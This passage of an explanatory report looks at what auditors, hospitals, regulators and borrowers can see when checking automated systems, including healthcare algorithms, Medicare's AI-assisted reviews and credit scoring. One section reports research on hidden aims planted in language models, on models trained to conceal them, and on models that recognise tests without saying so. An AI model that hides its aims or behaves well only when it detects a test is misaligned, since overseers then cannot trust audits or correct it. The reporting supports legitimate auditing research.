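The first term, which is never negative, measures how much the extra inputs move the predictions for patients in the same current health. The second term, a covariance, measures how closely those movements follow real need. If past spending changes the predictions a lot but is only weakly related to need among equally healthy patients, the error goes up. A vendor could therefore announce improved accuracy, measured against cost, after making the system worse at its stated purpose.

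Researchers have also tried to identify bad targets before anyone deploys a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity, which compares possible targets. Its developers say it could identify the least biased one in the care data from just 1,024 patients. But someone must first think of the alternative targets and have data on them.

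### When the outputs fit several objectives

Most overseers have less access than Obermeyer and colleagues did, and may have to infer the target from a system's decisions. Imagine a care programme with two places and four patients:

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Rank by need | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $4,000 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | $9,000 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | $8,000 | 3 | 2 |
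| D | 1 | $2,000 | 4 | 4 |

The software enrols B and C. An auditor who sees only the records of B, C and D would find nothing wrong, because B and C are both sicker and more expensive than D. Ranking these three patients by need gives the same order as ranking them by cost. If the auditor also sees A's record, they can rule out ranking by need, which would have enrolled A and B.

Even then, the auditor has not proved that the software ranks patients by cost alone. It might add *w* dollars to a patient's predicted cost for every chronic condition. Patient C would still rank above A as long as

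8,000 + 3*w* > 4,000 + 5*w*

which is true whenever *w* is below 2,000. A pure cost ranking and one that adds $1,000 per condition would both enrol B and C. The auditor would need more patients to tell them apart.

The same outputs can fit several objectives, and an overseer can tell which one a system is optimising only from cases where those objectives would lead to different outputs. Even a very large sample may contain few cases that distinguish predicting illness from predicting cost, because sicker people usually cost more to treat. The most informative patients may also be missing from the records because they could not get any care.

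Kusner and Loftus (2020) also note in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that many different causal models can produce the same data, so an auditor usually cannot tell from data alone which one is right. They recommend experiments, such as submitting two profiles that differ in only one respect. An auditor with permission to run the care software could invent a patient like A and see where the software ranked them. An auditor with neither this access nor the developers' record of the target may be able to document a disparity but not know what caused it. Obermeyer and colleagues write that outsiders "can only guess" at the mechanism.

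### Why language models are harder

The care software's developers had at least written down its target. No such record exists of what language models, the systems behind chatbots, have learned to aim for. An "aim" here means a consistent tendency to produce some result, such as pleasing the user, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers know the loss function they used to train a model, but the model can pick up aims that are not specified in it.

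Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *AuditBench*. They trained a language model on 40,000 invented documents that described a fictional AI called PRISM-4 as having a particular habit, such as flattering users. When they then prompted the model to act as PRISM-4, it showed the same habit. Someone who inspected the loss function would have found only ordinary text prediction.

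Language models produce open-ended text instead of a single ranking, so an auditor cannot simply compare cases side by side. Some aims affect many answers, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, may affect only answers on a certain subject. Asking the model directly may not help, because training can teach it to give answers that conceal the aim.

To test whether auditors can overcome these problems, researchers plant an aim in a model and challenge auditors to discover it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has repeatedly used such an "auditing game". It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, including putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor wins by identifying that motivation. In earlier experiments, some tools made this possible by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviours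 to the training data. That would not always work outside the game, since the relevant data might be extremely rare or no specific data might be responsible.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) reported on a version of the game in which the auditor could not see the data that had planted the motivation. The auditor, an AI agent, had a new tool that translates a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) into ordinary text. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% without it, even when it had other tools for studying the model's internals. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time.

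A natural language autoencoder is itself trained on a proxy. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The descriptions became more informative during training, but they sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

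Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of models and tools. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 models, using two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to disclose it. An AI auditor then investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, in which another AI wrote many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well overall.

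Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool worked more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents about the behaviour. It helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models had also gone through the stronger form of training against disclosure. In a real audit, the auditors do not know which of these cases applies.

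The auditor in these experiments also knew there was something to find. Suppose instead that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that an auditor finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

The audit has cut the risk by more than half, but it has not shown that the model is safe.

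### Hidden aims and interpretability in late 2026

Developers now use these methods on models they plan to release. Anthropic used its activation-reading tool in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the models recognised tests more often than their written output showed. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions suggested awareness of the test 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations. The descriptions can be wrong, but if these figures are roughly right, auditors have the same problem as the one who never saw patient A, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would look just like one that always behaves well.

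Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, now puts less emphasis on understanding models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models in full and towards solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand all the mechanisms of neural networks, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

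Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it for signs of a hidden aim. Auditors may soon learn less from this reasoning, however. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

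Developers do not rely on audits alone when they judge whether a model has a hidden aim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour across contexts. Misalignment means aims that conflict with what the developers intended. The company bases this judgement on its assessment of the models, how it trained them, its experience with earlier models, and experiments with deliberately harmful training. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

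## What goes unseen in hospitals and health insurance?

Hospitals buy much of their prediction software and depend on vendors for information about it. In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals in the state about the decision tools they had bought. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026) to the federal government. The hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models, and vendors often treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether bias remained.

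### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It needs prompt treatment, but its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Epic, which makes the electronic records software that many American hospitals use, also supplies a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using the model, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

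Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

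The main measure was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing produces an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every case correctly has an AUC of 1. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but the number of alerts does. The researchers used a score of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended. Their published figures imply these totals:

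| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, yet it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 sepsis cases the model caught, so staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one patient whose treatment was late.

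Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Tuning might have improved the results, but the need for it also means that Epic's published accuracy was a poor guide to what a hospital would get without it.

The original version of the model treated a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, which helps explain why the model added so little. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model registers the order at 10:15 and raises the patient's score. At 13:00 a blood test shows organ damage, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the alert time with the formal onset would credit the model with almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor had acted first. The patients who most need an alert are those whose doctors do not yet suspect anything, and they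 have no antibiotic order to raise their score.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this timing matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, again with Michigan patients. Across 77,582 stays, the AUC was 0.62 when they counted all the scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they dropped every score that came after doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, such as taking a blood culture or giving antibiotics. The antibiotic input may not explain the whole drop, because doctors also order more tests for patients who worry them, and a model can pick up that worry from the tests.

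The model did better in some other places. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. Alerts may still help when the AUC is low. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), a randomised trial in one emergency department, showed the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and hid them for others. Patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The trial had only about 600 patients, but it tested whether care improves when staff see the model's output, which is what matters most to a hospital.

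In October 2022 Epic overhauled the model, as Ross reported for the health news site STAT in *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms*. Epic changed the variables and the definition of sepsis onset, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The Michigan results come from the original version, so a hospital that uses the new one needs new results from its own patients.

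Researchers could count the model's errors without knowing its formula, but they needed its scores, the patients' records and the time to compare them, which a large university hospital has and many small hospitals probably lack. Knowing the model's inputs also helped, because someone unaware that it used antibiotic orders would have had less reason to discard the late scores and might have accepted the figure that made the model look better.

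### Disclosure to the hospitals that buy

From January 2025, a federal rule gave American hospitals a right to some of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. If that software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, the developer had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

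- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer had validated it, and how well it performed
- plans for maintaining and monitoring it

People often call such a document a "model card" and compare it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

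ONC removed both requirements in a final rule issued on 26 October 2026, and the change takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed eliminating 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. It eliminated 14 and revised another seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Removing the model cards was among the proposals it kept.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The health department expects the whole rule, not just the part about the cards, to save $1.55 billion.

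Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital teams that choose software, approve it and monitor its safety, rather than for bedside clinicians. These teams could ask for a card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results.

This reply seems right about who needs the information. A committee deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert in every ward has far more use for a description of the training data than a doctor with a few minutes to see one patient. But the reply does not show that committees read the cards. In its proposal, ONC had said there was no public evidence that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a source attribute. The California Department of Justice answered that providers it had spoken to considered clear information from vendors important. It also cited a survey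 by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The respondents were members of a group that promotes such labels, and people can value a document they never open. However, the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to scrap it, so there had been little time for evidence of use to build up.

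A card's usefulness also depends on what the vendor puts in it. A card could give an accuracy figure without describing the sample behind it, as the NarxCare manual did. California acknowledged that some cards might be inadequate or even misleading, but argued that this was a reason to improve them.

Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may well succeed, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Hospitals cannot always rely on the FDA instead, because many decision-support tools fall outside its review of medical devices. No federal certification rule will require developers to keep monitoring a predictive tool after a hospital starts using it, so the tool may go unmonitored unless the hospital checks its own results.

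### Medicare's AI-assisted reviews

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has seldom made doctors ask permission before a procedure. Such approval, called prior authorisation, is common in Medicare Advantage, the version run by private insurers. On 1 January 2026 the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), extended it to 13 services under traditional Medicare in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is called WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, and should run until the end of 2031.

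CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or waste, or of low value to patients, including steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Emergency care is exempt. A provider can skip the advance request, but then faces a review after the procedure and before payment. In each state, a private company does the reviews with the help of AI.

These companies earn a share of the savings, as much as 20% according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". By contrast, Medicare pays its ordinary regional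 contractors for the cost of their reviews.

Suppose a company gets 20% of the cost of any procedure it denies and is reviewing one that costs $1,000. It earns nothing for an approval and $200 for a denial, unless the patient wins on appeal. CMS also lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores, which reflect how prompt and accurate their decisions are. But the deduction is only 5–10%, according to an internal CMS guide that EFF obtained, so a denial that stands would still bring in at least $180.

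If *q* is the chance that an appeal overturns a wrongful denial, the company's expected pay for that denial is 200(1 − *q*) before any deduction. This is above zero unless every such denial is overturned. A successful appeal takes away the company's gain but adds no fine. A company might still approve requests properly for other reasons, including its reputation and the risk of losing the contract, and the formula does not prove that any company denied a request to make money. But CMS cannot rely on the payments to prevent wrongful denials, so it has to check denials.

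### Who reviews a denial

The main safeguard is that a human clinician must review every denial. CMS says on its website that licensed clinicians determine all recommendations not to pay, using standardised and evidence-based procedures, and that the pilot leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports EFF's concern that reviewers may lack the time or authority to override the software. A clinician's signature on a denial does not settle this, because it does not show how long or how carefully the clinician reviewed the case.

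Some clinicians doubt that reviewers see the whole file. One told KFF Health News that reviewers had asked for imaging already in the file (*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

In May 2026 the GAO concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the pilot took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot.

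### The compliance letters

Between January and March 2026, CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about problems with their work. Hanson describes what they contained:

| Company and state | What CMS raised |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients |
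| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | An online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

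CMS could therefore see much of what was going wrong, and it acted, but patients, doctors and the public lacked that information. EFF had requested records on 29 January under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to federal documents. It sued on 25 March, after CMS had missed its legal deadlines and released nothing. About 1,000 pages came out in September. The letters followed on 27 October, in a further batch of more than 800 pages that Cohen and Guariglia (2026) introduced in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. Some of the trouble had already surfaced on 2 September, when a law firm's client alert, Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), reported that CMS had required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing its 72-hour deadlines.

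The September records include one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Ohio's early approval rate was therefore a very misleading measure of the AI's judgement.

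Doctors reported patients in tears from pain while they waited. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. The Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called such a delay "unacceptable", according to the Miami Herald. The survey is small and comes from hospitals that dislike the extra paperwork, but the government's own records also show long delays. Neither source records how many patients went without care they needed.

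### The Texas approval rates

In Texas, the AI reportedly approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians had reviewed them, which appears to show how often humans overruled the AI. EFF's complaint of 25 March quoted both figures from the *Washington Post*, which attributed them to officials, before CMS had released any records. Nonalgorithmic presents the figures as something the released records revealed, but EFF's September account of those records gives no approval rates for Texas. The figures may well be correct, but they rest on the newspaper's reporting.

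Out of every 100 requests, 38 did not get approval at the first stage and 22 more had it by the end. If reviewers overturned none of the first 62 approvals, the share of non-approvals that they reversed was

(84 − 62) / (100 − 62) = 22 / 38 ≈ 58%

If they did overturn some approvals, they must have reversed even more of the non-approvals to reach 84%, so 58% is the minimum.

The software may not have rejected any requests. Since only a clinician can deny a request, the software might approve the clear cases and refer the rest to a person. The 38 would then be referrals. A high approval rate among them would be unsurprising and would not show that the AI was wrong about more than half of them. The wording of the reports also differs. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission" and reports that the rate rose after physicians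 at Cohere Health, the Texas company, reviewed the requests. If doctors' offices sent in missing documents in the meantime, some approvals would reflect better paperwork rather than disagreement with the software.

The complaint compares Texas with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approve more than 92% of requests. The comparison is weak evidence of wrongful denials, since CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected they were overused.

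To work out how often the AI is wrong, an overseer would need to know what the software recommended for each request, what the clinician then decided and whether the provider had added anything in between. EFF's complaint quotes a list, from CMS's call for applications, of measures the agency planned to collect from the companies. The list includes the number of requests, processing times, approvals and denials, resubmissions and the results of appeals. It does not mention what the software recommended before a clinician saw the case.

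## What can banks, supervisors and borrowers see in automated lending?

American bank supervisors published advice on checking models in 2011, nearly 14 years before a federal rule gave hospitals a right to information about their prediction software. Lenders also have a strong commercial reason to watch their models, because they lose money when borrowers default. Supervisors can demand a bank's records, and rejected applicants have some right to an explanation in the United States and the European Union. But how much lenders, supervisors and applicants can see still depends heavily on who built the model.

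### Effective challenge

Model risk management is how banks try to avoid losses and bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on it, usually called SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's reference number. According to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026), insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies also based their own rules on the guidance because it was the most concrete document available.

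A central idea in the guidance was "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to change a model. Suppose a bank's developers have mistakenly treated overtime as permanent income. A reviewer with no statistical training may not notice the error. A reviewer whose bonus depends on lending volume may notice it and keep quiet. A junior analyst may report it well but lack the standing to get the model changed.

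The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms. The new version still covers testing, monitoring and vendors' products, and a summary by RegAlert, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), lists independent challenge among its main points. But according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore normally cover a model that predicts default from card transactions, but not a language model that reads an applicant's payslips and recommends a refusal. The agencies said they planned to request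 public comments on banks' use of such systems.

The agencies also state that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. KPMG, the accounting firm, explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. This could make it harder to deal with a monitoring gap early, because if a bank has never checked its model's errors, both the bank and its supervisor may be unaware of any unsafe practice.

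### Why bought-in models are harder to challenge

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of AI use that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. The 118 firms that answered included 50 UK banks. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 34% said they completely understood the technologies they used, and 46% said they understood them only partially, mainly because they understood models they had bought less well than those they had built. Third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. They supplied 64% of the uses in risk and compliance, whose staff check other departments' models.

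The regulators have since carried out a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, relayed some of its results from the *Financial Times*. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the vendors. About 100 firms completed the survey. The 24% is not directly comparable with the 34% from 2024, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI. In both surveys, firms rated their own understanding, and they may have overrated it if they were unaware of gaps in their knowledge.

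A bank can test a credit score it buys from a vendor without seeing how the score is calculated. Suppose the vendor predicts that 2% of borrowers with a score of 700 will default. If 40 of the bank's own 1,000 borrowers with that score default, the actual rate is 4%, and the score understates the risk. But the bank's reviewer may not be able to tell whether the vendor's data is out of date, the bank's customers are unusual or one of the inputs is faulty. Even if the reviewer finds the cause, the bank may not be able to get it fixed, since the vendor controls the model and may serve many other banks. The bank can raise the minimum score it accepts, negotiate with the vendor or stop using the score.

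Explanation software can also be hard to use on someone else's model. In the 2024 survey, 64% of firms using AI used Shapley values, a method of dividing a prediction among its inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk of default for the average applicant. For one particular applicant, it would predict 6% if it took account only of income, 10% if it took account only of missed payments, and 16% with both. The method averages the effect of adding each input first and adding it last:

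income: [(6 − 4) + (16 − 10)] / 2 = 4 points

missed payments: [(10 − 4) + (16 − 6)] / 2 = 8 points

Together these account for the 12-point difference between this applicant and the average one. To calculate these contributions, the bank has to run the model repeatedly with different inputs, which it cannot do if the vendor supplies only the score. The result also shows only how much the missed payments affected the model's output, not whether the applicant missed them.

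### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which decided who would get one and on what terms. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination. A customer service agent had been unable to explain the difference, and the bank required new customers to wait six months before asking for a higher limit. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

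New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, investigated and published its findings in the *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It looked for intentional discrimination and for "disparate impact", where an apparently neutral policy produces unequal results for a protected group.

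The department analysed the data using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. A simple version for credit limits would be

limit = *a* + *b*₁(income) + *b*₂(debt) + *b*₃(credit score) + *g*(woman)

where the last variable is 1 for women and 0 for men. If *g* is close to zero, women and men with the same finances are getting similar limits. The department found that applicants with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind.

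Goldman Sachs was also able to give the department its reasons, such as debts, income or missed payments, for every decision people had complained to the department about. Many complainants assumed that spouses who shared their finances would get the same terms. But the spouses typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one was named on the mortgage or had a long history of using several cards.

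The finding has limits. The department did not publish its estimates or a full list of the variables it used. The data probably did not include the entrepreneur and his wife, because he lived in a state where spouses own property jointly by law, and New York is not one. A regression of this kind can also miss inequality that comes from the credit characteristics themselves. Suppose women's credit scores are 40 points lower on average because mortgages are more often in their husbands' names, and each point adds $50 of credit. Women would then get $2,000 less credit on average even if *g* were zero. The department acknowledged this wider problem, writing that lawful credit scoring can still "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality".

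The department did criticise Goldman Sachs's customer service and transparency. It thought the bank had seemed unprepared for a complex model to produce results that surprised applicants, and that better explanations could have reduced the confusion. The bank had re-examined both couples' files within days of the complaints, raised the women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait. Raising the limits may have been fair to the two women, but other customers could easily have taken it as an admission that the model was biased.

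In this case, some customers stopped accepting the system even though no one had shown that it discriminated. The bank had the reasons for its decisions and could give them to its supervisor, but the customers and the agent they spoke to did not have them. The customers' suspicion was reasonable given what they could see, since a biased model might have produced the same pair of credit limits. The complaints do not show how many other people lost confidence in the card, which had attracted millions of applications in its first few months.

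### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from the 1970s, prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that this duty also applies when lenders use complex algorithms. The reasons must be specific and accurate (CFPB, 2022). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary, explains that a lender is not excused because it cannot identify the reasons for its model's decisions.

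The CFPB withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the use of sample forms for refusal notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau said it might reissue some of the many documents it withdrew that day, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the law it interprets, so lenders must still give reasons. But they no longer have a clear official warning that being unable to explain a model is no defence.

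The New York State Department of Financial Services points out that federal law requires lenders to explain why they refuse credit, but not why they grant it on poor terms. In the Apple Card case, this meant that a woman whose credit limit was a twentieth of her husband's had no right to an explanation.

### One refusal, explained badly and well

An explanation can be true and still be no help to the applicant. Suppose a lender requires at least 600 points and scores an applicant as follows:

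| Factor | Applicant's file | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 500 |
| Annual income, at 2 points per $1,000 | $50,000 | +100 |
| Length of credit history | 8 years | +40 |
| Share of card limit in use | 30% | −30 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | 1 | −60 |
| Total | | 550 |

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant whose credit score includes a missed payment by a stranger with a similar name. If the lender writes only, "Your score was below our minimum," the statement is true but gives the applicant nothing to check. It would be much more useful to write that the score included one missed payment on a particular card in March and would have been 610 without it. An applicant who has never owned that card would immediately see the mistake and could ask the lender and the credit agency to correct it.

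A notice that gave only "missed payments" as the reason would fall somewhere in between. It would not identify the account, but it would give the applicant a reason to look for it in their free annual credit report. Mistakes like this are common enough to matter. The New York department cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study that found 5% of consumers' credit reports had errors serious enough to make borrowing more expensive.

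### When a credit score counts as a decision

In the EU, borrowers' rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the new law generally permits significant automated decisions if there are safeguards.

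After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in its SCHUFA judgment (CJEU, 2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank counted as making a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information.

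The ruling puts the duty to explain a score on the company that can explain it, but whether the ruling applies depends on how lenders use the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, found it less clear that a SCHUFA score is a decision and noted that the judges had relied on the German court's description of banking practice. If a bank refused half the applicants with low scores after considering their other circumstances, the agency could argue that the score was only advice. To answer that, an applicant would need to know how the bank used scores, which they could not learn from the score or the agency's formula.

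### What explanation a borrower is owed

In the second case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, identified in court as CK, a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. The agency later told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

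An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly. The agency provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to act. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and other people's scores from the same period, so that she could check the calculation.

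The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. This applies even if the system is complex, and handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the national court confirmed that the good score Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK differed from the assessment that led to her refusal, the company also had to explain the difference.

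Telling people what would have changed the result does not always help them find an error. In the earlier example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of $75,000 would have raised the score to 600. The applicant would understand the refusal a little better but still not know about the stranger's missed payment. The court treated checking the data as a separate matter, covered by a person's general right to see the data a company holds about them. An applicant looking for mistakes should therefore ask for both the explanation and the data.

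A short explanation is also harder to verify than a formula. CK could not have tested whether the agency had weighted her data equally. The court's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this problem. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The court held that EU law does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. A borrower may still never see the formula, but an independent body can compare it with the explanation. That body needs the skills to do so, and the Vienna court had needed an outside expert.

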